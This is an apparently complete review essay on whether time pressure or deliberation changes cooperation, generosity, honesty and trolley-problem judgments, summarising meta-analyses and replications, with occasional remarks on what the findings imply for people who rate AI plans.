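Everett, Ingbretsen and colleagues (2017), in *Deliberation erodes cooperative behavior*, used a prisoner's dilemma with 1,140 Americans recruited online. Participants first practised on an example and could not continue until they had entered every payoff correctly. One group then had to choose within 15 seconds, another had to wait at least 15 seconds, and a third chose at their own pace. The delayed group afterwards played an extra round under time pressure, and the researchers excluded anyone who was late in that round. Similarly slow people were therefore excluded from both the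 time-pressure and delay groups. The time limits led to the loss of only about 2% of participants.

Cooperation was 63% among hurried participants, 57% among those who decided at their own pace, and 49% among delayed participants. The 14-point gap between the hurried and delayed groups was well beyond chance. It persisted when the partner belonged to a rival team and when the game presented payoffs as losses. When both conditions applied, cooperation was 62% in the hurried group and 35% in the delayed group.

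Everett and colleagues thought that the delay had a larger effect than the time pressure, although neither group differed significantly from the participants who set their own pace. It is odd that the delay mattered more, because people in a pilot study took a median of 17 seconds without any instructions, so a compulsory 15-second wait should have slowed few of them down. Some of the eight-point drop may be due to chance or a response to the instruction itself.

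The study also used deception. The researchers told participants that their earnings depended on both players' choices, but paid everyone the same 70 cents. Participants who realized this had no reason to play seriously. A further 18% had quit during the instructions and training, before the timed decision. Similar proportions quit in each condition, so this does not bias the comparison, but the people who remained were probably more patient than most.

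In Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), *Is intuition really cooperative?*, 935 British participants played a 40-pence public goods game for real money, some deciding under time pressure and others after a delay. Anyone who broke their time rule earned nothing from the game. The researchers also let everyone practise with the on-screen slider beforehand. In the earlier experiments, hurried players first met the slider when they had to decide, and it started in the middle, which could have drawn hasty contributions towards half. In this study, 90.0% of hurried players and 92.7% of delayed players obeyed the rule, and their average decision times were 6.9 and 32.9 seconds.

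The result depended on how the researchers explained the game.

| Instructions | Hurried minus delayed (percentage points) | 95% interval | Understood the dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text, as in 2012 | +7.44 | −0.22 to 15.10 | 43.3% |
| Short text with an earnings calculator | +4.75 | −2.81 to 12.32 | 51.4% |
| Long text with formulas | −0.49 | −7.93 to 6.95 | 31.8% |

The gap under the short text was statistically significant by a test that compares ranks instead of averages. Isler and colleagues had expected no gap under the long text, because its analytical style might make everyone reflect. They therefore pooled only the other two conditions, which gave a gap of 6.1 points. A sceptic could pool all three, which gives a gap of about four points, with an interval that just includes zero.

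Among people who read the short text, time pressure had a clear effect only on those who understood that the game pitted self-interest against the group's interest. The hypothesis predicts this, since deliberation can lead players to a selfish choice only if they see that there is one. But the effect was smaller in the calculator version, which people understood best, and the much larger replication found no effect among players who understood the payoffs.

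Three years later, *Religion, Parochialism and Intuitive Cooperation* (Isler, Yilmaz and Maule, 2021) reported another experiment led by Isler, in which 1,280 practising Christians played a prisoner's dilemma with fellow believers, atheists or partners of unstated religion. Another 1,280 participants were atheists. Hurried players had ten seconds to decide and delayed players had to wait 20, and about 81% of the Christians in each group complied with these limits. In the planned analysis, time pressure did not raise cooperation. In an exploratory analysis of all 2,560 people, cooperation was 4.2% higher after delay, and the difference was larger among those who understood the game. Patterns found in exploratory analyses tend to vanish in later studies, so this is weak evidence that deliberation promotes cooperation. The experiment is better evidence that time pressure does not reliably raise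 cooperation even when most participants comply with the time limits.

### Three meta-analyses

Any one of these experiments could have produced its result by chance, so meta-analyses are a better guide. Three of them cover much the same literature. In *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, Rand (2016) reported that promoting intuition increased pure cooperation by 17.3% in relative terms, or about six percentage points. In *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited*, Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues (2020) included nearly twice as many participants, partly by adding the replication's 21 laboratories. Rand (2019) responded to an early version of their paper in *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation*, using an even larger collection of experiments.

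| Meta-analysis | Experiments | Effect of promoting intuition, everyone included | Same, without emotion instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rand (2016) | 51 on pure cooperation, of 67 studies in all | about 4.2 points | not given |
| Kvarven and colleagues (2020) | 82, with 29,315 people | 2.19 points | about 1 point, not significant |
| Rand (2019) | 91 | 3.1 points | 1.6 points, significant |

The estimate of 2.19 points is an average across experiments whose results ranged from −9 to 32 points. Kvarven and colleagues attributed 62% of this variation to something other than chance and found that most of it came from six experiments, which supplied 7% of the data. In those six, researchers told participants to rely on emotion instead of reason. The average effect was about 15.5 points, compared with 0.6 points for time pressure. Without the six emotion experiments, the overall effect fell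 to about one point, and the share of variation not due to chance fell to 20%.

The average effect in preregistered studies was 0.79 points, again not significantly different from zero. Preregistration stops researchers from choosing, after seeing the data, whether to count the late players. The preregistered studies include Everett and colleagues' experiment, with its 14-point effect, so the low average is not the result of leaving out favourable studies.

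Rand and Kvarven's team disagree about three things, including which games to count. Kvarven's team had counted only games in which players move once and at the same time, and Rand argued that this choice produced the null result. Rand also counts decisions made in response to a partner's move and decisions in the last round of games with a known end, because defecting earns more in those cases too. When Kvarven's team added those decisions in several combinations, the estimate never rose above 1.8 points or became significant.

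The second dispute is about compliance. Rand expected larger effects in studies where more people followed the instructions. Kvarven and colleagues found no clear relationship between compliance and effect size, either across all the experiments or among the time-pressure studies. They also cite a 2013 study by Gustav Tinghög and others, which solved the compliance problem by announcing the time limit in the instructions and still found no effect. Rand had objected to that procedure because the announcement could distract people while they learn the rules.

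Rand's third argument is that many participants misunderstand the games, which would weaken any effect. The best evidence against it is the 21-laboratory replication, where the gap was −0.64 points among the 2,304 players who answered the payoff questions correctly. Rand and the critics still agree that researchers need better designs, in which participants understand the game and follow instructions.

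Their final estimates are also closer than their conclusions. Rand's 1.6 points is significantly above zero and Kvarven's one point is not, but the two figures differ by about half a percentage point. A single experiment could hardly settle which is right. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ between two equal groups, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need a total of about

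N = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

participants, where σ is the standard deviation. Contributions in these games have a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points. For a difference of one point, N is therefore 4 × 7.84 × 1,600, or 50,176 people. That is about 14 times as many as took part in the replication. In standardised terms, the effect would be a Cohen's d of 0.025.

The same arithmetic is a reason to doubt striking results from small experiments. Many early studies of intuitive cooperation had a few hundred participants. With 200 participants and a standard deviation of 40, a difference must be about 11 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is one point, every significant result from an experiment of that size exaggerates it at least elevenfold.

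### Does "use your heart" change how people think?

The six emotion experiments are the exception. Their 15-point effect is large, and it would matter for oversight if it came from a change in how much people thought. But it could also be a demand effect, in which participants work out what the experimenter seems to want and do it. Kvarven and colleagues suspect that people hear "use your heart" as a request to be nice and "use your brain" as advice to look after their own money. With a ten-second limit, by contrast, participants may guess that the study is about speed, but they cannot easily tell whether the researcher hopes for more generosity or less.

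In *Asking people to use "your heart, rather than your brain"*, Kara-Yakoubian (2022) reports that Manja Gärtner, David Andersson, Daniel Västfjäll and Gustav Tinghög tested these instructions on 1,828 people chosen to represent the Swedish population. One group was told to decide "by relying on your heart, rather than your brain", another was told the reverse, and a third received no such instruction. The heart group cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma than the brain group. The brain instruction lowered cooperation by more than the heart instruction raised it. People who habitually rely on intuition responded no differently from people who habitually deliberate.

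Isler and Yilmaz's comparison of methods offers a way to choose between the two explanations. In their experiment, the emotion instruction reduced reflection, and a ten-second limit reduced it about two-thirds as much. If reduced reflection caused the extra cooperation, and cooperation rose in proportion to that reduction, time pressure should raise cooperation by about ten points, but the pooled estimate is 0.6 points. Late answers could explain some of that gap, but probably not nearly all of it.

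The brain instruction fits the reflection account even less well. Telling people to use reason did not improve their answers in Isler and Yilmaz's experiment, whereas a similar instruction produced most of the effect in the Swedish experiment. The instruction seems to have changed how much people gave without making them reason better. The comparison is rough, because the experiments used different wording and populations, but it favours the view that participants were responding to what the words implied.

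A request to use one's heart could direct attention to the other player's situation and briefly make people care more about it, even if they have no wish to please the experimenter, so the effect need not be a mere artefact. Either way, designers of an oversight process face the same practical problem. An instruction such as "assess this plan rationally" may lead an overseer to give more weight to costs and less to the people affected, even if the overseer thinks no harder than before. The designers would then wrongly attribute to reflection a change caused by the wording.

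### The effects that remain credible

Time pressure, cognitive load and the other manipulations that do not mention emotion probably raise cooperation in one-shot games by an average of zero to three percentage points. The published significance levels imply an interval of roughly −0.1 to 2.1 points for Kvarven's estimate and 0.4 to 2.8 for Rand's. Three points is 1.2 cents in the 40-cent game. The effect on people who do hurry could be larger, because these averages include players who answered after the deadline. The 21-laboratory replication is compatible with an effect of up to about seven points among players who answered in time.

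The 2012 results seemed to contradict Christiano's guess that modest amounts of thinking produce modest changes in values. Later evidence removes most of that contradiction, at least for ten seconds of thinking.

An average effect close to zero could still hide larger effects that cancel out. Capraro describes a public goods experiment in which time pressure had no overall effect but made generous people more generous and competitive people more competitive. The review also reports that Judd Kessler, Hannu Kivimaki and Muriel Niederle found that time pressure raised cooperation when the benefit of cooperating was less than twice its cost, and mostly lowered it when the benefit was more than four times the cost. If that pattern is real, researchers can get either result by changing the payoffs. In *Social Heuristics Hypothesis*, a chapter of an open textbook, Horowitz and Michalaki suggest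 that hurried people are more likely to be generous when something draws their attention to what others will receive.

Across the replication's 21 laboratories, the standard deviation of contributions averaged about 35 percentage points among hurried players and 36 among delayed ones. If time pressure strongly pushed different people in opposite directions, the hurried group's contributions would be more spread out. The extra seconds changed neither the direction nor the spread of people's choices by much. The differences between laboratories were far larger. Hurried players gave 44% of their money in Barcelona and 86% in Budapest, and delayed players gave 50% and 80%. If overseers' ratings vary in a similar way, the choice of overseers would matter much more than whether they had ten extra seconds.

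## Does thinking longer change giving or honesty?

Contributions to a public goods game depend partly on what people expect the other players to do. The dictator game removes that complication because the recipient has no say. An overseer's ratings also affect people who have no say in them, though the overseer usually gives up nothing. In experiments on giving, thinking longer has almost no effect on average, though individuals sometimes decide to give more or less.

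### Sixty experiments on giving

A meta-analysis published in 2020 pooled 60 experiments with 12,574 people in 12 countries. In most of them, participants divided money with another participant, and in the rest they could donate to a charity. The researchers included only experiments that used real money, involved no deception and made giving costly. They compared people under time pressure, cognitive load, depletion or a prompt to rely on intuition with people who had more opportunity or encouragement to think.

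The average effect of promoting intuition was a Cohen's d of −0.015 (95% confidence interval −0.070 to 0.041), where negative values mean less giving. In dictator games, the share that people give away typically has a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, so the interval runs from roughly 1.8 points less giving to 1 point more. For someone dividing $10, that is between 18 cents less and 10 cents more. None of the four methods had a detectable effect when analysed separately.

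Individual experiments were less uniform. In 13 of the 60, the confidence interval excluded zero, with intuition reducing giving in eight and increasing it in five. If intuition had no effect anywhere, chance alone should produce about three such results. The excess could mean that thinking increases giving in some settings and reduces it in others. It could also mean that researchers tried several analyses and reported the ones that showed an effect. The meta-analysis favored false positives as the explanation, after finding that the differences weren't explained by the amount of money at stake, the type of participant, the country, the method of promoting intuition, or whether the recipient was a charity or a person.

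The framing of the choice was a possible exception. In eight experiments, the money started with the recipient and the player decided whether to take it. Compared with the usual version, promoting intuition made people more generous in these experiments, by a d of about 0.3. The difference was clear across all the experiments (p = 0.005) but doubtful in comparisons within the same study (p = 0.07). One proposed explanation is that hurried people tend to leave money where it is. If so, quick judgment would favour existing arrangements, whoever benefits. A hurried overseer might protect a hospital's night ward from closure but reject a proposal to open the same ward elsewhere.

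### Does intuition make women more generous?

Four years earlier, Rand, Brescoll and colleagues (2016) reported in *Social Heuristics and Social Roles* that the effect of intuition on giving depends on gender. They pooled 22 dictator-game experiments with 4,366 people in total, including 13 unpublished experiments of their own. Promoting intuition raised women's giving by 3.8 percentage points (95% interval 1.9 to 5.7). Men gave 2.0 points less, but that change just missed statistical significance.

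Rand and colleagues' explanation extends the social heuristics hypothesis. Unlike cooperating, giving brings no gain even in repeated dealings, because handing someone $5 and getting $5 back later leaves nobody better off. A habit of giving should therefore form only in people who suffer for seeming selfish. They cited research in which people liked, hired and promoted women less when the women didn't seem caring enough, and argued that women learn to give without thinking about it.

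Researchers tested this on 1,831 participants who had rated themselves on ten traditionally masculine traits, such as dominance, and ten traditionally feminine ones, such as warmth. Deliberation reduced giving more among women who described themselves in masculine terms than among other women. This fits the idea that all women acquire a habit of giving but only some endorse it on reflection. However, the experiments used recall prompts, which are a weak way to change how much people reflect.

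The 2020 meta-analysis could calculate separate effects for women and men in 50 experiments. A positive number means that promoting intuition raised giving.

| Experiments | Women (d) | Men (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 from the 2016 analysis | 0.135, significant | −0.078, not significant |
| 32 added later | −0.070, not significant | −0.066, not significant |
| All 50 | −0.008, not significant | −0.079, significant |

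The effect among women disappeared in the newer experiments. The small effect among men is more consistent and implies that they give about two points more when they think longer. Even so, the difference between women and men across all 50 experiments could be due to chance, so there is little reason to expect reflection to affect male and female overseers differently.

### Do opposite effects cancel out?

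Thinking longer seems more likely to have opposite effects on people whose existing preferences differ. Psychologists measure social value orientation, the weight someone gives to other people's payoffs, by having them choose between ways of dividing money. *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation* (Andrighetto, Capraro and colleagues, 2020), a meta-analysis of eight studies with 5,232 people, found that strongly prosocial people were quick to cooperate and strongly individualist people were quick to defect. People with weaker preferences took longer and made less extreme choices.

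These decision times don't show what a generous person would do with another minute to think, so they don't establish that intuition is generous in some people and selfish in others.

The 2020 meta-analysis team designed an experiment to detect a conflict between intuition and deliberation, whichever of the two favored self-interest. Half of 198 students made 16 choices in which they could gain only at another student's expense. For the other half, the option that paid them more also paid the other student more. Everyone then spent five minutes on the Stroop task. If the first group's choices had used up self-control, that group should have done worse. It averaged 146 correct answers, against 149 in the other group, a difference that chance could easily produce. The experiment could reliably detect only an effect size of 0.4 or more, and it relied on the disputed theory of ego depletion,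 so it doesn't settle whether intuition and deliberation conflict.

More direct evidence comes from asking the same person twice. Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys (2021), in *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices*, ran seven two-response studies with about 750 people. In a typical choice, participants could keep 61 points and give 39, or keep 51 and give 49. They gave their first answer under cognitive load, within two to six seconds depending on the study. They could then take as long as they liked to give a final answer, and in four of the studies they had to wait at least ten seconds. Both answers could count for real money.

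About 83% of the final choices were the same as the first. This was true of 85% of the final selfish choices and 81% of the final prosocial ones. The published counts are also broken down by game. In the ultimatum game, where the participant could accept or reject another player's unequal offer, the prosocial choice was to reject it, which left both players with nothing.

| Game | Unchanged | Selfish to prosocial | Prosocial to selfish |
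|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game (three studies) | 84.4% | 9.6% | 6.1% |
| Ultimatum game (two studies) | 85.5% | 8.4% | 6.1% |
| Public goods game (two studies) | 78.5% | 7.7% | 13.8% |
| All seven studies | 83.1% | 8.8% | 8.1% |

Only about one choice in six changed, and the changes went in opposite directions, so they nearly cancelled out in the average. This could explain why experiments on giving and cooperation find such small effects. Preventing people from deliberating can alter only the choices that deliberation would have changed, and the average moves only by the difference between the changes in each direction.

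The public goods game is the exception. In both studies, more choices changed towards selfishness than towards generosity, as the social heuristics hypothesis predicts. The net difference was six points overall. Bago and colleagues acknowledged this but pointed out that most selfish choices in that game had needed no deliberation either.

Neither guessing at first nor sticking to a first answer to look consistent explains the result well. When one option was better on both selfish and prosocial grounds, between 77% and 97% of first answers picked it. Separate groups who answered only once, with no time limit, made selfish choices about as often as the main groups did in their final answers, with gaps of seven percentage points or less.

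The studies are less informative about long reflection. With no time limit, people who answered only once took about 2.5 seconds over a dictator game, compared with 2 seconds for the hurried first answers. People have little to think about when choosing between two splits of 100 points, even if they have to wait ten seconds. Bago and colleagues note that the participants knew only the payoffs, and that deliberation may matter more when people learn about the other player's reputation or past behaviour.

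The studies also can't show how many of the changes came from reasoning. No group gave two hurried answers, so nobody knows how often people would have switched without time to reflect. In the first four studies, participants at first rated the choices they later changed as about nine points harder, on a 100-point scale, than the ones they kept. Some may have been almost indifferent and switched for no particular reason.

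Whatever the cause, these changes matter for an AI that learns from one person. An AI that had learned to predict a participant's hasty choices in these games would have been wrong about roughly one in six of that participant's considered choices, even though hasty and considered choices were about equally selfish on average. Averaging over many overseers would remove most of that error if their changes of mind went in different directions.

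### What people read before they choose

Someone with little time to decide may miss some of the facts, whereas dual-process accounts assume that people know the facts and differ in how long they think about them. Teoh, Cho and Hutcherson (2025), in *Information Prioritization Underpins the Flexible Expression of Social Preferences Under Time Constraints*, recorded what people looked at before they chose. Their 200 participants, recruited online in the United States and Canada, repeatedly decided whether to accept a proposed division of money or keep a default of $50 each. The screen hid the proposed amounts, but participants could see their own by moving the mouse over one area and their partner's by moving it over another.

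Participants had 1.5 seconds for the whole task in some rounds and 10 seconds in others. Half the participants played a dictator game. The rest played a version of the ultimatum game in which the partner could veto the participant's choice, leaving both with nothing.

Under time pressure, participants in the dictator game did not look at both amounts in about 60% of rounds, compared with 6% when they had 10 seconds. In the ultimatum game, the figures were 33% and 3%. Participants therefore made many hurried choices without knowing what they or their partner could get.

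In the dictator game, more selfish people were more likely to look first at their own amount, and more prosocial people at their partner's. Time pressure strengthened this tendency. In the ultimatum game, where an offended partner could cost them money, participants were more inclined to check the partner's amount first.

These first looks predicted choices more strongly under time pressure, except among the most selfish dictator-game players, whose first looks already predicted their choices when they had plenty of time. Once a statistical model included first looks, it no longer needed separate time-pressure effects for selfish and generous people, or for the two games.

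Time pressure also made people less generous overall. According to the model, someone who made the generous choice half the time with 10 seconds to decide would make it about 42% of the time with 1.5 seconds in the dictator game, and about 45% of the time in the ultimatum game. Hurried people looked at their partner's amount less often in both games. The drop was smaller in the ultimatum game, where the partner had a veto, but Teoh and colleagues had expected the threat of a veto to make hurried people look more often.

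The experiment suggests that extra time may change a choice by letting people read something they would otherwise have missed, rather than by helping them restrain a generous or selfish impulse. If reading is the main factor, the effect should fade once people have seen all the facts, whereas if self-control is the main factor, more time should keep changing their choices.

The small effects in ordinary dictator games fit the reading account. A player who sees that she can keep 61 of 100 points already knows that the other player gets 39, so she has nothing more to read. The public goods game in Bago and colleagues' studies required more reading because its payoffs filled a table of eight numbers. In a pretest, people needed about six seconds to read it. Participants changed 17% of their answers when they had six seconds to give the first one and 25% when they had three. Some of the apparent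 second thoughts may have come from people who had not finished reading when they first answered, but this is only weak evidence because the two studies recruited different kinds of people.

The evidence for the reading account has weaknesses too. Teoh and colleagues did not control which amount people saw first, so people who had already decided to be selfish might have looked at their own amount first because of that decision. They also excluded 239 of the 439 people they recruited, including 51 who usually chose without looking at anything in at least one of the time conditions. Most experiments on giving show all the amounts at once, so people are less likely to miss one.

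AI oversight is more like the dictator game with hidden amounts than the ordinary one. Suppose the plan to close the ward is 40 pages long, with the savings on page 1 and the risks to patients on page 30. An overseer with five minutes reads about the savings and approves, but one with an hour reaches the risks and refuses. The extra time changes the decision even though the overseer's values and self-control stay the same. Designers could get much of the same effect by moving the risks to page 1. They should also worry about what overseers choose to read, because people who care mostly about costs may start with the budget and run out of time before they reach the risks to patients.

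### Do people lie more when they think less?

Overseers also have to report honestly on their own work, for example on whether they read the plan they rated. Researchers often study this kind of honesty by having people roll a die in private and paying them more for reporting a higher number.

*Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis, Verschuere and colleagues, 2019) pooled 73 experiments with 12,711 people. When the victim was abstract, such as the research budget, promoting intuition raised the odds of lying by 46%. If 40% of people would normally lie, about 49% would lie when intuition was promoted. When the lie cost a specific person money, promoting intuition made no detectable difference. Köbis and colleagues suggested that an intuitive reluctance to hurt others cancels out the intuitive appeal of the money.

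That explanation relies partly on the claim that cooperation is intuitive, which has since weakened. The data also have problems. Thirty of the 73 experiments used depletion, only 16 involved a specific victim, and the difference between the two kinds of victim was borderline (p = 0.052). The contrast is sharper in the seven most precise experiments, where intuition reduces lying when there is a specific victim. But all four of those with a specific victim came from Valerio Capraro and collaborators. Capraro had already reported in *Does the truth come naturally?* (2017) that time pressure made people more honest in games where they could deceive another player.

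Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since tested the idea directly in a preregistered experiment, *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*. They had 764 people in China roll a virtual die three times on their phones and report the first result, for one yuan per point. The first roll was never a six, so everyone could gain by lying. Some participants had 13 seconds for the whole task, and others had no limit. Some believed they were splitting seven yuan with another participant, so claiming more would leave that person with less.

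The cheating rate was 27% under time pressure and 25% without it, and the effect of time pressure did not depend on who would lose money. People cheated more when another participant would lose money (30%) than when nobody in particular would (22%), although a reluctance to hurt others should have had the opposite effect.

The experiment neither confirms nor rules out the earlier result, so it remains unclear whether haste makes people less honest. With an abstract victim, time pressure multiplied the odds of cheating by 1.17. The interval, from 0.72 to 1.90, includes both no effect and the earlier estimate of 1.46. The time pressure was also mild, since participants without a limit took only 14 seconds on average.

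### A theory of self-protection

In the 2024 journal version of his review, Capraro combined meta-analyses of cooperation, giving, truth telling, reciprocity and moral rules against harm. He concluded that intuition mainly serves self-preservation. People intuitively avoid being harmed and dislike having less than others. They also avoid harming others, especially when doing so might also harm themselves.

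The theory can explain the null result for dictator games, because giving money to an anonymous stranger protects nobody from harm. It has more trouble explaining some other results. If a dislike of getting less than others is intuitive, people should reject unequal offers at first and accept more of them after thinking. That happened in the first of Bago and colleagues' two ultimatum studies, but in the second, people rejected more offers after thinking. Cheng's participants also cheated more when they knew another person would pay for it.

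The theory suggests a different worry for oversight than the social heuristics hypothesis does. A hurried overseer may reject any plan that could lead to blame, including one that would help many patients at a small risk to the hospital's reputation. More time might make the overseer less defensive and more willing to approve plans that do some harm for a larger benefit.

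## Does thinking longer change moral judgments about harm?

A better-known theory also predicts that overseers who think longer will more often accept harm for a larger benefit, though for a different reason. It comes from research on sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others. Experiments support the prediction weakly at best. Getting people to deliberate more, or less, barely changes how often they accept the harm, though instructions about how to think can matter.

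### The switch and the footbridge

In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen, and someone can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Either action kills one person and saves five, but people judge them very differently. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016), 59% of participants who had to wait at least 35 seconds before answering said it was right to hit the switch, and 15% said it was right to push.

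Psychologists call an answer utilitarian if it accepts the sacrifice, because utilitarians judge an action by its overall consequences. They call a refusal deontological, after theories that judge an action by whether it respects duties and rules. People can give either answer without holding the matching theory.

The psychologist Joshua Greene, who co-wrote the 2012 paper on intuitive cooperation, developed an influential explanation with several collaborators. In this theory, automatic emotional responses lead people to reject harm for the greater good, and controlled reasoning about costs and benefits leads them to accept it. The thought of pushing a man to his death provokes a strong emotional response that few people override. Hitting a switch provokes a weak response or none, so more people decide by weighing costs and benefits. More deliberation should therefore make people more willing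 to accept harm for the greater good, especially in "personal" dilemmas like the footbridge, where the agent does serious bodily harm to a particular person.

### Slower answers or fewer of them?

The early evidence for the theory came from response times. In a 2001 experiment, people who approved of the harm in personal dilemmas took especially long to answer, as if they had to overcome a first reaction. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) recounts that this pattern disappeared when other researchers removed a few dilemmas describing acts that more than 95% of participants condemned. Greene largely accepted the criticism and pointed to a newer experiment.

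Greene and four colleagues published that experiment in 2008. They had 82 students read dilemmas that appeared on a screen one character at a time while digits scrolled past underneath. Under cognitive load, the students also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. If accepting the harm takes controlled reasoning, load should make acceptances slower, rarer or both. Load slowed acceptances by about 0.75 seconds but did not make them rarer, and it had no effect on the speed of refusals.

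For oversight, it matters a great deal whether a distracting task makes approvals rarer or only slower. Suppose that 60 of 100 overseers approve a plan to take a scarce drug from one patient and save five others with it, and that they need six seconds each to decide. If a distracting task makes them take 6.75 seconds and the same 60 still approve, the AI receives the same ratings. The delay offers some evidence about how people reach the judgment, but it gives no reason to expect more approvals from people who think longer.

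The delay is an ambiguous clue. Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* raised the possibility that watching for digits interferes with counting lives. If so, the delay may have little to do with deliberation in general.

Some later experiments did find that people under cognitive load were less likely to accept killing one person to save others, but these findings are also open to dispute. In one experiment, load reduced acceptance when the killing would save five people but not when it would save 500. Quinlan and Cohen describe how critics took this result as evidence that people with less chance to think became more utilitarian. Without load, people treated five and 500 much the same, and only those under load or time pressure were more willing to kill one person to save 500 than to save five.

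### What 68 studies add up to

A meta-analysis published in 2024 pooled 68 studies with 14,003 people. Each study used cognitive load, depletion, time limits or an induction, and asked whether a sacrifice was right or acceptable. The meta-analysis excluded studies that asked what participants would do themselves. The average effect of thinking more was a Hedges' g of 0.06 (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12, p = 0.057), where positive values mean more acceptance of the harm. Hedges' g is Cohen's d corrected for small samples. If half of people accept a sacrifice when they think less, an effect of 0.06 would raise that share to about 53%, and an effect of 0.12 would raise it to about 55%.

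| Results included | Effect of thinking more (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.12 |
| Personal dilemmas only | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.13 |
| Personal dilemmas that divide opinion | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Several methods combined | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.00 |
| Successful check that the method worked | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.21 |
| Peer-reviewed studies | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Theses and other unreviewed work | −0.05 | −0.24 to 0.14 |

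Greene's theory predicts the largest effect in personal dilemmas, but the estimated effect there was no larger than elsewhere. None of the four methods had a significant effect when used alone. Studies that combined methods, for example a time limit with an instruction to answer intuitively, should have influenced people's thinking the most, but they found a small effect in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts.

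The row most favourable to the theory contains the studies that checked whether their method had worked, usually by comparing response times. This comparison can show that people took longer, but not that they spent the time weighing lives against rules. The meta-analysis also found effects of 0.15 among students and among Europeans, which nobody had predicted. With this many subgroups, a few will look significant by chance.

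Selective publication may explain the remaining average effect. Almost no small published studies had results against the theory. One standard correction, which fills in the studies that seem to be missing, added 17 results and moved the estimate to −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.05). Another correction gave −0.11, but it tends to overcorrect.

A defender of Greene's theory could object that the experimental methods often fail to change how people think. According to the meta-analysis, such studies would then be uninformative, and so could not support the theory either. This is a fair response about the theory, but it gives little help to a designer who wants to know how reflection affects overseers. Isler and Yilmaz found that the standard methods seldom make people think more than they normally would, so even a precise estimate of no effect is little evidence about an overseer who thinks for an hour.

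Another objection is that many of the studies were small, few were preregistered, and almost half reported no check on the method. But excluding them would also remove much of the evidence for the theory. If trolley cases are a poor measure of utilitarian thinking, that also weakens the theory, since most of its support comes from those cases. The meta-analysis did leave out experiments that changed people's mood, which its search was not designed to find. The two it mentions gave the theory no clear support.

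### Eleven hundred people with 35 seconds

Tinghög and colleagues ran one of the largest single tests, with 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had to answer each dilemma within 35 seconds, and the other half had to wait 35 seconds before answering. Besides the trolley cases, participants judged whether to redirect deadly fumes from a hospital room with three patients to a room with one, and whether to throw an injured passenger, who would die anyway, out of a sinking lifeboat.

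| Dilemma | Accepted the harm under time pressure | Accepted the harm after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66% | 59% |
| Footbridge | 25% | 15% |
| Fumes | 59% | 55% |
| Lifeboat | 46% | 51% |
| Average | 48.6% | 45.3% |

The difference in the averages could be due to chance. Its p-value of 0.103 implies a confidence interval from about one point less acceptance under time pressure to seven points more, so any drop of the kind Greene's theory predicts is probably very small. In the footbridge case, where the theory predicts the largest drop, hurried people were ten points more willing to push, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. *Mixed Evidence for a Dual-Process Theory of Ethical Cognition*, a set of lecture notes, cites a 2020 study by Rosas and Aguilar-Pardo in which extreme time pressure also made refusals less common.

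However, hurried participants may not have read the dilemmas properly. The footbridge text is about 120 words long and takes many adults half a minute to read, so people with a 35-second limit have a few seconds left for judgment and are tempted to skim. Someone who misses that the stranger must be pushed by hand is judging something closer to the switch case. The researchers checked that time pressure made people more intuitive, but in a different task with much shorter limits.

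In a separate experiment with 311 Swedish students, acceptance of harm was slightly lower under mental depletion or a memory task (46.0% against 50.7%). Greene's theory predicts a decrease, and although this one was not significant, the data are compatible with a drop of up to about ten points. Across both experiments, men accepted the harm in 53.0% of their judgments and women in 44.2%, a gap larger than the average effect of either manipulation.

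### Asking the same person twice

Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) used the two-response design to measure how often people change their minds about a sacrifice. Quinlan and Cohen give the approximate results.

| First answer | Second answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the harm | Accept | 74% |
| Refuse | Refuse | 10% |
| Refuse | Accept | 11% |
| Accept | Refuse | about 5% |

Nearly nine in ten of the people who accepted the harm after reflection had already accepted it when answering quickly. Bago and De Neys wrote that cases of deliberate correction "were the exception rather than the rule". *Dual processes and moral conflict*, an earlier paper that De Neys co-wrote, reported experiments using cognitive load, which also suggested that accepting and rejecting the harm both come to mind intuitively.

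The table still gives Greene's theory some support. Acceptance rose from about 79% to 85%. Roughly half of those who first refused went on to accept, while only about one in 16 of those who first accepted went on to refuse. Reflection seems to have changed the judgments of a minority of people, mainly in the direction the theory predicts.

However, careless first answers could produce much of this asymmetry. Suppose that 85 of 100 people would accept the harm after reading carefully and 15 would refuse, and that 13% of each group press the wrong key when hurried. About 11 people would then appear to switch from refusing to accepting, and two would appear to switch the other way, though nobody had changed their mind. Deliberation itself therefore probably shifts the average by between zero and six points. About 84% of answers stayed the same, almost exactly the share that Bago and colleagues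 later found for choices about money.

### Greene's reply

Greene has since conceded that neither kind of judgment is reliably faster. Both can come to mind quickly, and people may need further thought to decide between them. But Greene maintains that they come from different systems, one more emotional and one more rational. The more emotional system attaches a value directly to an action, based on past experience, so pushing someone feels wrong. The more rational system works out what each action would cause and compares the outcomes.

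The main evidence for this version comes from patients with brain damage. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, whose emotional responses are weaker than normal, accept sacrifices far more often than healthy people do. People with damage to the hippocampus, which helps in imagining outcomes, refuse them more often. Quinlan and Cohen are unconvinced by the brain evidence in general. One influential study of prefrontal damage had only six patients, and they argue that supporters of the theory keep revising its map of the brain to fit unexpected results.

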